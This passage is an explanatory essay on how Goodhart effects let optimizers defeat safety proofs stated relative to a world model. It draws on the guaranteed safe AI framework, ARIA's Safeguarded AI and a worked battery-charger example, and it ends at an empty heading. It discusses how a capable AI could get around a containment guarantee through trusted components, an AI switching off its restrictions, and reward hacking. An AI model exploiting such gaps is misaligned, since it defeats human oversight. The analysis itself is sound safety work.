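# Goodhart effects on safety proofs stated relative to a world model

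## What a safety proof relative to a world model claims, and how optimization can undo it

A formal safety proof is a computer-checkable mathematical argument that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. If the system acts on the physical world, the proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond, and the proof holds within that model. Goodhart's law is the observation from economics that a measure tends to lose its connection with what people wanted from it once they select hard on it. This can affect safety proofs when an optimizer, a program that searches through many candidate plans, looks for the best plan that comes with a proof. Every proof it returns can be valid, but the plan it chooses can be one of the few for which the world model is wrong.

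### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names a family of proposals that rest on such proofs. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, using the world model's variables. The verifier provides a certificate, which is an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but the checker, the program that accepts or rejects it, can be a few hundred lines of code. People can then use a plan from an AI they do not understand if they trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

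The case for proofs starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple's post *A list of core AI safety problems* argues that a property tested on only some of the possible states may fail on the rest, and that only an argument covering all states can rule that out. Dalrymple concedes that nobody will have enough information about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence leads to catastrophe. In practice, he expects a proven upper bound on the probability of harm.

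A battery charger makes the parts concrete. All its numbers are invented. An optimizer looks for the fastest schedule, meaning the current to apply at each moment, that takes a pack of 50-ampere-hour cells from 10% to 80% of full charge. The safety specification is that no cell exceeds 60 °C. The world model treats all cells alike and predicts the temperature $T$ of a cell from the current $I$:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = R\,I^2 - h\,(T - 25)$$

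The cell gains heat in proportion to the square of the current and loses heat in proportion to how far its temperature is above the coolant's. The coolant is at 25 °C, and the cell starts at that temperature. The engineers fitted the equation to logs of ordinary charging sessions, none above 180 amperes, and set the heat capacity $C$ to 1,000 joules per degree, the resistance $R$ to 0.002 ohms and the cooling rate $h$ to 0.75 watts per degree.

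A constant 178 amperes completes the charge in 708 seconds, with a predicted peak of 59.8 °C. The optimizer's best schedule with the same predicted peak starts at about 233 amperes, tapers to 138, and takes 695 seconds. It is faster because, under this equation, heat that enters early has time to leak away before the charge ends, which allows a higher current at the start. Both schedules pass the checker because the equation's solution stays under 60 °C. To save 13 seconds, less than 2%, the optimizer has moved the starting current well beyond anything in the logs.

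In the formal version of the definition, Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model map each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set can represent outcomes to which nobody can assign a single probability, such as what a human bystander will do. The specification assigns each pair of plan and world model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that a cell overheats, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The charger's equation is the simplest case, with one outcome per schedule.

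The result has the form "plan P meets specification S in model M". Spelled out for the case without probabilities:

$$\text{every outcome that } M \text{ allows for } P \text{ satisfies } S$$

The proof's conclusion carries over to the real battery only if the real outcome of P is among the outcomes that M allows. The proof does not establish this premise, which is the familiar objection that a proof is only about a model. The definition does require it, since the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many outcomes rather than too few. Goodhart's law matters here because the premise concerns one particular plan, and a model can satisfy it for nearly every schedule anyone has tried but fail it for the one the optimizer picks.

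How likely that is depends on where the model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from none at all, through black-box simulators trained on data, to causal models audited by human experts and, finally, formally verified abstractions of physical law. They expect engineers to write the model by hand where the environment is well understood, as for aircraft controllers, and to need machine learning for very complex environments such as economies and ecosystems. They also note that learned models are prone to confident mistakes in novel situations, and a strong optimizer is likely to create such situations.

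### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backs this kind of work with £59m through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. In early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA dropped the machine-learning track in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so most of the capabilities a dedicated team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway.

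Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, moves the £18m set aside for that track into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first field of application. Ammann also considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple now an adviser, and the programme runs to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22m, and the agency has cancelled a planned second call for systems that control physical processes. ARIA also runs a rolling call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate red team will attack each verified system.

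Safety proofs about software still rely on world models. A threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do, serves the same purpose for code as the temperature equation does for the charger, and Dalrymple and colleagues list it as the world model in one of their examples. As proofs become easier to produce, safety claims depend more on the model. Ammann writes of the programme's own tools that when proof search scales up, what people must take on trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

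### Goodhart's law and its four effects

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Later writers stretched the law to cover almost any misuse of a metric. In 2017, the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed them further. In that paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy measure. The paper describes a regulator who cannot observe the goal and therefore keeps every state in which the measure reaches some threshold.

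The regressional effect is that selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. The student with the top mark in a large exam was probably both good and lucky, and will tend to score a little lower on a second exam. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high reading predicts high values of both. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic of the effects, and unavoidable for any inexact measure.

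In the extremal effect, selection pushes the system into states where the relation behind the measure no longer holds. For example, some wind gauges read too low in winds above their design limit, so a rule that predicts storm damage from measured wind speed fails in the worst storms. The rule may have always omitted terms that are too small to notice in ordinary weather, or it may be exactly right in ordinary weather but stop holding beyond some threshold.

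The causal Goodhart effect arises when someone intervenes on a measure, or on something that merely correlates with it, and thereby breaks the measure's link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise a class's grades by editing the grade book, without teaching the students anything. An inspector who only selected schools with high grades would not cause this effect, because selecting schools does not change their grades.

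The adversarial effect requires a second agent with a different goal, who exploits the gap between the measure and the intended goal. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the effects often occur together.

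### A certificate as a measure

For a safety proof, the measure is "certified safe in M" and the goal is "safe in the world". The checker plays the same role as the regulator's threshold, keeping only the plans whose proofs pass. The optimizer then picks from those plans by some other standard, which for the charger is speed.

A yes-or-no safety verdict removes only some of the optimization pressure on a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, in order to relieve that pressure. A schedule that peaks at 40 °C then counts as no safer than one that peaks at 59 °C, so nothing pushes the search towards ever stranger ways of being safe. But the search still favors faster schedules, which pushes the plan up against the 60 °C limit, where a small model error is enough to determine whether the cell overheats.

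The errors are also spread unevenly over the candidates. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the schedules that pass the checker would overheat a real cell because the equation underestimates its heating. A passing schedule picked at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of being bad. But a schedule whose heating the equation underestimates can carry more current and still pass, so the bad schedules are concentrated at the fast end of the list. Among a million passing schedules, about a hundred would be bad, and the fastest could easily be one of them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this tendency in systems that plan with learned models, where optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The blog post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares it with overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits its training data in some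 odd way that fails on new data.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested two kinds of verifier by having each pick the best of N candidate answers, then scoring the pick by its true quality. With a sound verifier, which executed the candidates, true quality kept rising with N and reached 0.83. With a learned verifier, the verifier's own score kept rising, but true quality peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. A certificate resembles both verifiers. The checker is sound about M, so barring bugs, no amount of search will get a false proof past it. But M itself is often fitted to data, like the learned verifier, and more search gives more chances to find the places where the fit is bad. Dalrymple remarked in the ARIA interview that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. That is right,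 but the proof covers only the cases in M.

A probabilistic guarantee can have the same gap. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule that accounts for model error. If the world model M is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step over $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in M should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With twelve one-minute steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1%, that probability is 98.8%. But if the engineers estimated $\epsilon$ from ordinary charging sessions, it is the error rate for ordinary schedules, while the rule requires the error rate for the schedule that the search selected.

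An error bound that covers every plan would solve the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one with a known limit for all feasible policies, and proves what the limit guarantees. Suppose the evaluation that the optimizer uses differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy. Then the policy that scores best is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the truly best policy, because the scores can underrate the truly best by at most $\varepsilon$ and overrate the winner by at most $\varepsilon$. The arithmetic for a safety limit is simpler. If the equation is never off by more than 2 °C for any schedule the optimizer can produce, it is enough for the engineers to certify against 58 °C. But if they have only checked that error in the sessions they happened to log, they have learned little about a schedule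 that opens at 233 amperes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, on large sets of policies, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies equally or reproduces the true ranking exactly. Restricting the model to a small finite set of policies does not generally prevent this, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of non-exploitability holds.

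The theorem is about rankings by expected reward, and a safety proof needs much less than a correct ranking. An equation that overstated every temperature by varying amounts between 1 and 10 °C would rank many schedules wrongly but never pass an unsafe one. The theorem implies that a planner choosing freely in an imperfect model will sometimes prefer the worse plan. It still allows a model whose errors all fall on the safe side, which is the kind overapproximation is meant to produce.

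*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from recent formal work on how fast a measure degrades. In that work, the result depends on the tails, meaning how often very large values occur. If very large errors are rarer than very large values of the goal, hard selection still mostly finds good outcomes; otherwise it mostly finds errors. The paper considers the favourable case unlikely for general-purpose AI. It adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. This second argument is much weaker for a goal like the charger's, because engineers can put a thermometer on a cell and measure the equation's error at high currents before they rely on it.

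### Model error and wrong specification

A safety proof can mislead even when the world model is right about a plan, if the stated property is not the one people wanted. For example, suppose engineers prove only that a lithium cell will stay below 60 °C. Charging the cell too fast can deposit metallic lithium on an electrode and ruin it at temperatures far below that limit. The temperature equation may have been exact, but the engineers forgot to require that the cell stay undamaged.

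*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the two faults as model exploitation and reward hacking, and shows that they differ mathematically, so a remedy for a wrong objective may not work for a wrong model. We can tell them apart in a given case by imagining that the checker runs again with a perfectly accurate world model. If the plan now fails the specification, the original model was at fault. If the plan still passes but the result is unacceptable, the specification is at fault. When a cell's core runs hotter than its surface, the fault can be in either the model or the specification, depending on whether "cell temperature" in the specification meant the hottest point or the surface.

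### Four ways to overheat a certified cell

Each of the four effects can turn the charger's valid certificate into an overheated cell, with the specification exactly as the engineers wanted it.

In regressional Goodhart, the equation is off by a degree or two, and the error varies between schedules. The fastest schedule that passes is disproportionately likely to be one whose temperature the equation underestimates, so a predicted 59.8 °C turns out to be 61 °C.

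The winning schedule is an example of extremal Goodhart. It starts at 233 amperes, but the logs only cover currents up to 180 amperes, and somewhere between the two the cell's heating begins to increase faster than the square of the current.

The model's cooling rate is subject to causal Goodhart. In the logged sessions, the old charger sped up the coolant pump whenever it raised the current, so the fitted rate includes the pump's effect. The new schedule loses that extra cooling because it sets the current directly and leaves the pump idling.

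In the adversarial case, a supplier paid by charging speed knows that the temperature sensors that produced the logs missed short bursts of heat. The supplier submits a schedule of brief, intense pulses that is safe according to the equation but destroys the cell.

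## Reading the guarantee and listing what it assumes

In all four cases, the checker was right to accept the certificate, and the cell overheated because of something the proof assumed. An assessor would therefore learn more from working out what kind of claim the certificate makes, which models the claim covers, and what must be true of the real charger for it to apply than from rechecking the proof's steps, which the checker has already done.

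### What kind of claim it is

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes three kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement always holds in the model, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time. A proved bound limits a probability, for example by showing that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C. The weakest kind is a converging estimate, in which a program computes a figure that would reach a correct bound given enough time but may be too low until then.

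A charging schedule could come with any of three kinds of guarantee. The certificate for the constant 178 amperes is a yes-or-no proof. If the engineers let the coolant temperature vary at random, they could prove an upper bound on the chance that a cell passes 60 °C. Or they could simulate 1,000 charges under random conditions and report the share that overheat. Suppose their model includes a pump failure that occurs in one charge in 10,000 and always overheats a cell. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 simulated charges includes that failure, so the estimate could easily be zero. A proved upper bound would have to be at least one in 10,000.

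Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower half of the scale covers ordinary testing and automated searches for bad inputs, and levels 6 and 7 cover converging estimates. At level 8, the verifier also reports how much of the state space it has yet to cover. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. But their definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits a guarantee that only converges, so an assessor told that a system is "guaranteed safe" still has to ask which level its verifier reached.

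### Which models the claim covers

The definition also lets a guarantee refer to a single world model, a distribution over several, or a set of them. At a constant 178 amperes, the predicted peak is 59.8 °C with the resistance set to 0.002 ohms, as the engineers chose. If some cells had a resistance of 0.0021 ohms, they would reach 61.5 °C, and a certificate for the single model would not cover them.

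With a distribution, the calculated chance of overheating a cell depends on the weights. It is 10% if the engineers give the higher resistance a weight of 10%, and 1% if they give it a weight of 1%. The battery is the same in both cases, so an assessor should ask where the weights came from.

A certificate for the set has to hold at both resistances, even if the higher one is unlikely. The 178-ampere schedule fails, but a constant 171 amperes passes and takes 29 seconds longer. If the set describes human behaviour, the verifier has to check the plan against everything a person might do.

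A set needs no weights, but it does have to contain a model that is right about the plan. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, call a class of models misspecified when the true process lies outside everything the class can represent or closely approximate. Fitting such a class to data still produces a best model, but which one depends on the actions in the data:

$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)\,d\pi(a)$$

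Here $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution of consequences after action $a$, $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi$ describes how often each action occurs in the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

For the charger, $\theta$ is the resistance and $a$ is the current. If heating grows faster than the square of the current above 200 amperes, no single resistance fits every current. The logs contain nothing above 180 amperes, so fitting to them gives a resistance that works only in the lower range. Logging more ordinary sessions will make the engineers more confident in that value without revealing the error above 200 amperes.

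### The levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented". That condition matters because a model at a high level can still be wrong about a given plan, since the level describes how people built and checked the model. The table adds what each level leaves unproved.

| Level | World model | What remains unproved |
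|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and construction | Everything about the surroundings |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | That it predicts the chosen plan correctly. Nobody can read its assumptions off it |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes known scientific models seriously enough | That it gives enough weight to the causes that matter for this plan |
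| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | That the experts overlooked nothing relevant, and that the fitted numbers still hold under the plan |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it soundly simplifies the laws of physics | That those laws apply here, and that the starting conditions are right |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world | That a specification this general is enough to prevent harm |

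The charger's equation would be at level 3 once outside experts had audited it. Moving it to level 4 would mean proving that it never leaves out an outcome that the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. Nor would it be enough to determine whether a particular battery cell left the factory with a defect. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a level 4 specification to require that the system stays in conditions where the physical theories are accurate. If the charger's specification had a comparable clause limiting the plan to currents in the logs, the schedule that opens at 233 amperes would have failed.

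Level 5 restricts what anyone can prove, even though it sounds like the strongest level. It can cover a claim such as "the program never requests more than 180 amperes", which can follow from the code alone whatever the world is like, but not "no cell exceeds 60 °C", which depends on how cells heat up. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, with strong models of its engineering and weaker ones of the people around it. If the proof uses both, its conclusion depends on the weaker model too.

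### The error bound and its hidden condition

For a plan of 1,000 steps and a model error rate $\epsilon$ of at most 0.00001 per step, the rule $(1-\epsilon)^n$ puts the probability of safety at no less than

$$(1-0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.99$$

At each step, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the real outcome is among those the model allows. If this happens at every step, the proof covers the whole real run, so the run is safe.

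Multiplying the per-step probabilities is valid only if $\epsilon$ also limits the error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If the engineers know only each step's overall error rate, they can rely only on $1-n\epsilon$. The two results are almost the same in this example, but with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, multiplying gives 37%, while $1-n\epsilon$ is zero.

The engineers also have to decide what counts as a model error. The charger's equation is always off by some fraction of a degree, so if every deviation counted, the model would be wrong at every step and the rule would give no useful bound. They could allow a margin of, say, half a degree per step, prove the schedule safe for every temperature within that margin, and count only larger deviations as errors. If the certificate is a bound on probability, the two risks add up, so a 1% chance of harm within the model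 and a 1% chance of model error allow up to a 2% chance of harm in reality.

An $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident of it from testing alone, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent steps without a single error. At one step per minute, that is some 25,000 charges of twelve minutes each. And these could not be ordinary charges. Write $e(s,a)$ for the probability that the model is wrong in state $s$ under action $a$. Tests on logged sessions estimate the average of $e$ over the logged states and actions, while the rule needs

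$$e(s_t,a_t) \le \epsilon \quad \text{at every step } t \text{ of the chosen plan}$$

No logged session went above 180 amperes, so a model could have an average of 0.00001 and still be certain to be wrong at 233 amperes.

All four Goodhart effects affect the guarantee through this condition. Regressional selection favours schedules with a high $e$. Extremal plans reach states where nobody has measured $e$, and a few steps with a high $e$ there can use up the whole bound. In the causal case, the idling pump changes $e$ itself, even at familiar currents and temperatures. An adversary looks for the steps where $e$ is largest. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly argues that a model's accuracy in the abstract matters less than whether it stays faithful for the decisions people base on it.

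### Writing the list of assumptions

In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up, and concludes that people need to audit these most carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but an assessor can start by writing a list of what the guarantee assumes.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, provide a good example. They verified PocketFlow, a small software framework through which a language model acts on other systems. Their proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary requests and shows that, whatever it asks for, the framework only lets through actions that comply with a stated policy. They then list what the result still relies on:

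- the policy itself
- the definitions that link the abstract model to the running code
- the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface
- the proof tool and its compiler
- a small piece of unverified code that passes the AI's requests along

They also list what nobody has to trust, including the AI, its training and its prompts. Since the proof covers every request the AI could make, the AI can't find one that was left out, however long it searches. A capable AI could only get around the guarantee through something that does have to be trusted, such as an operating system with a bug that lets an effect bypass the interface.

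The same exercise for the charger's fastest schedule, the one that opens at 233 amperes, looks like this:

| Item | What to write down | The charger |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Each quantity in the model, what it stands for, and how accurate it has to be | One temperature for all cells, meaning the hottest point of each. The prediction must be right to 0.2 °C, the margin left below the limit |
| Ranges | The values for which there is evidence | Currents up to 180 amperes |
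| Initial state | What has to be true at the start | Every cell is at 25 °C and 10% charge, and none has a defect |
| Sensors | The measurements behind the model, and what they could miss | The thermometers caught every peak in the logged sessions |
| People | What users, staff and opponents might do | Nobody alters the schedule or blocks the coolant, and nobody with a stake in the result chose the test data |
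| Hardware | How the equipment has to behave | The charger delivers the current it is set to, and the pump runs as it did in the logs |
| Checker | The software behind the verdict | The checker has no bug that matters, and it accounts for rounding errors |
| Scope | The period and versions that the proof covers | A single 695-second charge, with the cell type and software that the engineers tested |

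The schedule's opening current contradicts the row on ranges, and its idling pump contradicts the row on hardware. An assessor could reject the schedule on either ground without knowing how cells heat up at 233 amperes. The 0.2 °C in the first row is also a warning, because the engineers would struggle to show that a fitted equation is that accurate. The row on sensors is harder to check from a desk, because someone would have to compare the thermometers with faster ones.

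Assumptions about people can also become false after a system goes into use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car with a long record of safe driving. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record may no longer predict the car's safety. A proof that relies on a fixed model of human drivers has the same weakness.

The row on scope follows *Towards Safe World Models*, which calls for stating the domain, threat condition, time horizon and version under which a safety claim was tested. The row also helps with a problem Ammann's thesis raises, which is how people who did not produce a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them. For example, a workshop may have replaced some of the battery's cells since the engineers certified the schedule. Ammann's earlier defence suggests binding the proof to the system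 cryptographically, but concedes that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### Whether the model can express the failure

Every assumption on the list can be true even if the model cannot represent the disaster in question. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives a method for spotting this, illustrated by a dispute about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob objects that it is aimed at the Moon's current position and is too slow to arrive before the Moon moves away. A model can help settle this without being accurate, but it must include the rocket's direction, a moving Moon and the flight time. In a model where the Moon stands still, the rocket always hits it, so the result cannot show whether Bob is right.

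The method is to write down the argument for failure step by step and ask what a model must contain to represent each step. Kovarik and colleagues apply it to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, without taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true. One of their conditions is that the model must contain an outcome that represents extinction, which rules out many of the environments in which researchers study AI. A boat-racing game, for example, has no outcome in which humanity dies out. Another condition, one of several alternatives, is that any restriction on the AI must be part of the modelled world. Otherwise the model cannot represent the AI switching the restriction off.

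Omitting an outcome from the world model is worse for a safety proof than modeling it inaccurately, because if no state in the model represents a failure, every plan is provably free of it.

Suppose one cell has a defect and gets hotter than the rest. Its own chemical reactions then release more heat, which spreads to its neighbours and could start a fire. To represent this, a model has to let cells differ in temperature, include the heat from those reactions, and let heat flow between cells. The charger's equation does none of these things, so the charger's certificate is no evidence against such a fire, even though preventing fire is probably the main reason for having a temperature limit.

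Kovarik and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary for a good model, but do not claim that they are sufficient. In the rocket example, a model that meets all of them might still leave out the width of the Moon. Each condition also tends to make the model more complex and harder to prove anything about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction from AI might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not it is real. The added complexity is a serious difficulty for proofs about an AI that can act on the world at large. It matters much less for a battery, where engineers can add separate cells and reaction heat and still have equations that a computer can solve. But they have to choose to add these details, and they have a reason not to, because a simpler model makes the proof easier.

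### The objection that proofs concern simplified models

Andrew Dickson, whom Ammann's defence quotes at length, objects that such proofs "will at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the program would run as designed, but no such guarantee about the physical landing or against a faulty transistor in the computer. Proofs about the physical world would also need detailed data on its starting conditions.

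Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only changes the problem to convincing everyone that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the framework's developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not.

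Ammann replies that a model can be right without being exact. If the model's only claim is that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, it can be correct without predicting the exact temperature or requiring complete data on the starting conditions.

The charger shows this. Removing the cooling term from its equation, so that every joule of heat stays in the cell, makes the model even simpler and less realistic. But the model then overstates the temperature of every schedule, provided the heating term is right and the coolant is never warmer than the cells. Under this model, a constant 138 amperes peaks at 59.8 °C. That current is well within the logged range, and the result no longer depends on whether the pump is running, but the charge takes 913 seconds instead of 708. Dickson is right that the model is severely simplified, but an assessor needs to know whether the simplification overstates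 or understates the temperature.

This works for the battery because even a crude upper limit on heat is useful, but it is much less clear that useful limits exist for harder cases. Ammann proposes one for viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. This is far easier than simulating a human body, and Ammann accepts that it would also block some useful gene therapies. But the check needs a complete list of the surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact with viral proteins. It also covers only infection, and a genetic sequence that codes for a toxin could harm someone without infecting a cell. A commenter under Ammann's post calls the claim that informative limits of this kind are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration project.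 Without one, an assessor has no reason to assume that a useful limit exists in a new domain.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". The first claim is true, but it does not show that the assumptions behind a given proof are better supported than those behind a set of tests. The second is only partly true. The charger's equation includes a cooling rate of 0.75 watts per degree without stating that this rate depends on the pump. A black-box simulator may have thousands of such unstated assumptions. Making them explicit takes additional work, which is the reason for writing the list.

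They also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. That suggests an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, but people would still have to write it down and audit it. In the same paper, they doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour both readable and highly accurate.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that most of the effort should go into threat modelling, since drawing up the list of assumptions is largely threat modelling. The proof also establishes that, if the assumptions hold, no overlooked combination of circumstances within the model could break the specification, which threat modelling alone cannot show. Another commenter under Ammann's post similarly describes the benefit as confining errors to the gap between the model or the specification and the world.

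The value of this depends on the domain. Ammann considers the approach best suited to well-understood systems that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and unsuited to making chatbots safe. The commenter who asked for a demonstration complains that advocates cite such systems to argue that proofs are feasible, but cite powerful AI in general to argue that they are necessary. An assessor can avoid this shift by treating a certificate as evidence of safety only in the domain that its listed assumptions describe.

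## Checking for errors that arise without extreme plans or an opponent

The world model can be wrong about a plan that stays within every range on the list of assumptions. Suppose the charger's optimizer may only use currents up to 180 amperes, which the logs cover, and nobody involved wants the certificate to mislead. A cell can still overheat for two reasons. Any fitted equation has small errors, and the search tends to choose schedules that those errors happen to favour (the regressional effect). The model may also rely on relations that held in the logs only because of how people ran the old charger (the causal effect).

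### How selection picks out errors

In the simplest model of the regressional effect, the measure is $M = G + \xi$. Let the goal $G$ and the noise $\xi$ be independent, average zero and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$. Among candidates with the reading $M = m$, the average noise is

$$E[\xi \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, m$$

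On average, noise makes up half of any high reading if its variance equals the goal's, and a tenth if its variance is a ninth of the goal's.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The recommended option tends to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. This does not depend on normal distributions. Write $V_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $\hat V_i$ for its estimate, $w$ for the option with the highest estimate and $b$ for the truly best one. Then

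$$E[\hat V_w] \;\ge\; E[\hat V_b] \;=\; V_b \;\ge\; E[V_w]$$

The first step holds because $w$ has the highest estimate, the second because the estimates are right on average, and the third because no option is better than the best.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 1,000 such options, the expected disappointment is 3.2. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected a faulty simulation, changing the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard deviation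 apart.

### Margins for the charger

A schedule's error is its real peak temperature minus the predicted one, so a positive error means the equation underestimates the heating. Suppose the errors are normally distributed across schedules, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A schedule with a predicted peak of exactly 60 °C then has a 50% chance of overheating a cell. If the engineers certify against 57 °C instead, a schedule at the new limit overheats a cell only if its error is above 3 °C. For a schedule that nobody selected, the probability is 0.13%.

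The schedule that the search returns can be much worse. Suppose the search picks, out of 1,000 schedules with independent errors, the one whose heating the equation underestimates most. The chance that its error exceeds 3 °C is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{1000} \approx 0.74$$

The optimizer has no access to the equation's errors, but selecting for speed leads it to schedules whose peak temperature the equation underestimates, because those schedules can carry more current and still pass. If the equation underestimates the peak temperature of a current pattern by 3.5 °C, the optimizer can scale the pattern up until the predicted peak reaches 57 °C, and the real peak is then 60.5 °C.

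The 74% figure is based on the assumption that the schedules differ only in their errors. If some patterns of current actually run cooler than others at the same charging speed, the winner is chosen partly because it runs cooler. The table shows how much these real differences help when the optimizer picks the best-looking of 1,000 patterns and the engineers keep the 3 °C margin.

| Real differences between patterns (standard deviation) | Average error of the winner | Chance that it overheats a cell |
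|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 °C | 74% |
| 1 °C | 2.3 °C | 17% |
| 3 °C | 1.0 °C | 2% |
| Any, with a pattern picked at random | 0 °C | 0.13% |

It also matters how independent the schedules' errors are. Two schedules that differ by a fraction of an ampere have nearly the same error, so searching a million small variations may be equivalent to searching only a few dozen independent candidates. If the engineers set the resistance slightly too low, the equation's estimates are too low by a similar amount for every schedule. A longer search cannot increase that shared error, but the margin still has to cover it.

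The engineers can respond with a wider margin. They would need 4.7 °C for 1,000 independent candidates, and about 6 °C for a million, to bring the worst case back to 0.13%. For the charger, widening the margin from 3 °C to 4.7 °C adds only 33 seconds. A constant 166 amperes meets the 3 °C margin and takes 759 seconds, while 159 amperes meets the 4.7 °C margin and takes 792.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which discounts each estimate according to its unreliability before anyone compares the options. If real differences between patterns have a standard deviation of 3 °C, errors account for a tenth of the variance in the equation's predictions. The winner of 1,000 will seem to run about 10 °C cooler than the average pattern at the same speed, and the engineers should attribute about 1 °C of that to error. To make the adjustment, they need to know how much the patterns really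 differ. It also corrects only the average error, so they would still need a margin for the rest.

### When the errors have heavy tails

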